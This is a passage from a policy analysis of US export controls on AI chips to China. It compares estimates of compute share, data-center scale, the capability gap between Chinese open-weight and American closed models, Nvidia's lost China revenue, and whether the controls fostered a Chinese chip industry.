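| Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* | chips by owner, in gigawatts of power | not given | about 11% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | chips by destination since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |

The methods behind these figures differ too much to show a fall from 15 to 10 percent. Researchers can verify only some Chinese clusters, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound. Measuring in gigawatts overstates China's computing power, because Huawei's systems use more than twice as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips and counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. Even with smuggled chips included, China had only about 9 percent of the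 world's total at the end of 2025.

China's computing power has probably grown enormously under the controls, even if its share of the world's total is small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and its growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year. A country with a steady tenth of that capacity would have 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about 36 times as many as three years earlier.

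The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. If American capacity grew at the world's rate of 3.3 times a year, the American lead is about 20 months, and China now has roughly as much computing power as the United States had in early 2025.

The difference is larger at the biggest sites. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the training efficiency assumed earlier for the H100, Horinger would need about five weeks to perform 10^26 operations, and Colossus 2 less than three days. Huawei's weaker software would probably widen the difference in practice.

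Horinger is also growing slowly. Epoch AI projects that its capacity will rise by about three quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents, by early 2028. The world's capacity would more than quadruple over the same period if it kept growing at its recent pace. Chinese companies may have larger sites that outside researchers have not identified. Still, the evidence of success is strongest for the controls' aim of denying China computing power on the largest scale. Horinger is big enough to train a powerful model, but a developer there could try far fewer ideas in a year than one with Colossus 2.

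#### How much of the gap is due to the controls

Some of the gap would exist anyway, because American companies spend far more. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so they have less money for chips. (They might earn more if they had more chips to serve customers with.)

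Chinese companies wanted more chips than they got, since in October 2026 they were paying three times the previous year's price for H200 servers. BIS approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips intended for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records mark them "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

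Even if all of those chips were H200s, the weaker of the two main models that qualified, they would equal the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. Full delivery would therefore have roughly doubled China's new supply, counting only these chips and Huawei's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considers a larger case, in which the United States exports three million H200s in 2026. That would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

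Companies may apply for more chips than they end up buying, so the license figures are an upper limit on purchases. The figures also don't distinguish the effect of American controls from that of Chinese ones. American controls were the main limit on legal sales until the summer of 2025. Since then, the Chinese government has kept out many chips that the US government would have let in.

### The gap between models

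Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison roughly measures the gap between the two countries' models, though it misses any Chinese company that keeps its best model closed.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated how far Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed closed models, using an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which did so 93 days before December 3, 2026, so the gap was about three months. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

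The size of the gap depends on when it is measured. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until the next strong release. DeepSeek's R1, whose release in January 2025 made many people doubt the controls, was 130 days behind when it launched.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, the public measure closest to a military use. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found that it performed about as well as a Claude model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. The US government's testing center, CAISI,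 judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

| Measurement | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general | about 3 months |

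Some of the general figures for the gap may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the model look better than it is.

None of these measurements suggests that the controls have produced a growing lead in general ability. AISI found that the gap in cyber ability had narrowed; for earlier open models it was six to ten months. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 surprised many observers, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the model had cut the overall gap to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. Ten weeks before the release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to twelve months behind in the most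 dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). His estimate covered only those abilities, and the later cyber tests are consistent with the low end of it.

In another test, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Chinese military hackers can download the same model. The controls may have delayed that ability by some months, and the delay helps most if defenders use their better models to find and repair flaws first.

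### Why a small gap doesn't settle the question

A three-month gap might show that chips matter less than the controls' supporters thought, but a follower can stay close behind a leader in several ways that have little bearing on how useful more chips would be.

One is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, and they publish many of them. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer weights, thanks to careful selection of its training data. The leader discovers what works by expensive trial and error, and followers can skip many of the failed experiments. But efficient methods also help companies with plenty of chips, so they don't remove the advantage of having more.

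Another is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, in February 2026. Outsiders cannot tell how much distillation has improved the Chinese models. If it has improved them a lot, the gap would stay small even with a severe chip shortage, as long as American companies keep selling access to their best models. Distillation alone would not put a Chinese company in the lead, because it requires a stronger model to imitate.

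Smuggled and rented chips further complicate the comparison. If Chinese developers trained their leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as their critics suspect, the models' quality is evidence that the controls failed to keep those chips from them. We can infer little from it about how the developers would do if the controls were effective.

American companies may also have better models that they have not released. Raschka notes that unreleased models may have reached the same scores earlier. If so, the gap between released models would understate the American lead, although Chinese companies can hold models back too.

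There is also evidence that factors other than chips matter. The best American open-weight model in early December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models, almost twice as far behind as Kimi. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips and faces no export controls. Skill and priorities must account for part of any gap between two developers, so the controls do not fully explain the American lead or why it is so short.

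Test scores also do not measure how many people a company can serve. China's shortage of chips limits that number, but Chinese developers can partly avoid the limit by publishing their models' weights. A customer in Ohio can then run Kimi in an American data center. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that the infrastructure behind the American advantage also gives Chinese models a way to spread. Export controls do not prevent this, because the chips never leave the United States.

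### What Chinese developers say

Chinese AI developers have been fairly open about the shortage. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has complained about the chip bans. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. He saw a less than 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

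In August 2025 an executive at Huawei, which sells AI chips, said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some.

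Both groups have an interest in what they say, since developers want access to better chips and Huawei wants customers. Prices are more reliable evidence, and the mainland price of an H200 suggests that buyers still value Nvidia's chips far above the Chinese alternatives. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* forecast something similar. It expected developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years and to use Chinese ones, despite their drawbacks, when they had to.

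China's shortage of computing power is real and probably slows its research. The shortage has had a modest effect on the best published Chinese models, perhaps because companies protect their most important training runs and cut back instead on experiments and serving users.

### What American companies lost

Nvidia's sales in China grew for more than two years after the first controls. The full-year figures below come from its annual reports. They are based on customers' billing addresses, include Hong Kong, and cover gaming hardware as well as AI chips. The last row covers only licensed sales of H200-generation products.

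| Period | Sales in China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022 | $7.1 billion | $26.9 billion | 26% |
| Year to January 2023 | $5.8 billion | $27.0 billion | 21% |
| Year to January 2024 | $10.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 17% |
| Year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion | $130.5 billion | 13% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $115.8 billion | 2% |

Until early 2025, the controls reduced China's importance to Nvidia, but not the amount of money it made there, which sales of the H800 and H20 sustained. Its sales in China fell sharply with the H20 license requirement of April 2025 and Beijing's campaign against Nvidia's chips. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and in October he said it was zero. Huang, whose company sells the chips, was using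 these figures to argue against the controls.

Nvidia's data-center computing revenue fell by 1 percent in the quarter to July 2025, mainly because H20 sales fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs. If H20 sales had held steady, that revenue would have grown by about 11 percent.

Thirteen percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 would be about $15 billion, roughly $13 billion more than its licensed sales in China. That difference probably overstates Nvidia's loss, because the company seems to have had more orders than it could fill that year, and some of any extra sales to China would have replaced sales to other customers. The estimate also leaves out whatever Nvidia sold in China without a license.

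Huang and others have argued that lost Chinese sales leave American companies with less money for research. Nvidia shows little sign of lacking money for research. Its operating expenses, which include research, rose 57 percent in a year to $9.2 billion in the October quarter, and the company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. The argument may be stronger for smaller companies that have benefited less from the AI boom.

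The controls may have reduced toolmakers' revenue from China. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. But most of that fall came in 2022, when exports dropped to $5.1 billion and the new controls applied for less than three months. The figures also exclude equipment shipped from other countries, which may have replaced some of the American exports. CSIS explains that until December 2024, a company could legally supply an advanced Chinese factory with equipment made abroad if no Americans took part.

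*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful study of suppliers, though it covers more than AI chips. It compares American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar companies that had no such customers. The affected companies' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent more around the announcements, a combined loss of some $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. Share prices reflect only what investors expected at the time, and Nvidia's shares later made one of the largest gains in stock market history. Still, the study shows that the controls hurt suppliers financially, and most of them did not have Nvidia's other customers to make up for lost sales.

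### Did the controls create China's chip industry?

Supporters say the controls slow China down, while critics say they push China to build an industry that will eventually replace American suppliers. Both can be right, since the controls could hold China back for ten years and still leave it with a stronger industry afterward. The predictions each side made between 2022 and 2025 help distinguish between the two claims.

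The first rules held less firmly than their supporters had expected. BIS had set the limit for Chinese factories at the 14- or 16-nanometer generation, but in September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC. SMIC had printed the chip's finest patterns in several passes, as TSMC had done for its own early 7-nanometer chips. CSIS sees the chip as part of a broader pattern in which American officials underestimated China's ability to work around technical limits.

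Progress has been slower since then. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a twofold advantage through 2030, because SMIC cannot buy the machines it would need to catch up. China has passed the limit the controls were meant to enforce, but they seem to have stopped it not far beyond.

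The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have worked better. CSIS wrote that they were meant to keep China at least two generations behind, and in September 2026 Epoch AI judged that Chinese HBM was two generations behind. However, the controls were then less than two years old, so they had not been tested for long.

Jeffrey Kessler forecast that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. That was probably too low, since Epoch AI also puts the number at about 800,000. But much of that production relied on foreign parts, so his figure may have been closer to what China could make alone. Chris McGuire forecast that Huawei's output would be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of just under 4 percent.

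The critics' most accurate prediction was that Nvidia would lose the Chinese market, which it did almost completely. But they expected Huawei to gain the business because American chips were unavailable, whereas in 2025 and 2026 Chinese officials turned away American chips that were on offer. Events have largely matched the Institute for Progress's forecast that Beijing would probably create artificial demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States sold.

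David Sacks's warning that Huawei would use its income from China to compete abroad has not come true on any large scale. Huawei still cannot make enough chips for its customers at home, though this could change if Chinese factories overcome the memory shortage.

Another critic, Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, said in January 2023 that if China could not buy advanced lithography machines, it would develop its own, though this would take time. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to build such machines before 2030. Wennink gave no date, so it is too early to judge his prediction.

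#### Chips and the tools to make them

China's chip factories were expanding quickly with American equipment before anyone restricted AI chips, so "create" is too strong a word. China set its goal of leading the world in chips in 2014, and over the next seven years its purchases of American chipmaking equipment rose from $1.4 billion to $6.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service.

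The controls changed the behavior of China's AI companies. In 2021 Alibaba had no commercial reason to adapt its software to a Huawei chip, because it could buy a better one from Nvidia. By 2026 it had several reasons to do so, so Chinese chip designers have more willing customers than they would have had in an open market.

This effect comes from the controls on finished chips. The controls on tools and memory work in the opposite direction, since they limit how many chips Huawei can make for those customers. So far the limit on production has mattered more. The Institute for Progress attributes the small output of Chinese AI chips to the controls on toolmaking. A government could keep those controls and still let finished chips be sold to China, which is roughly what the Trump administration tried with the H20 and the H200. That idea remains largely untested because Beijing refused to buy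 many of them.

The critics' argument should get stronger if Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026 and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China made for Huawei that year would raise its output to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.
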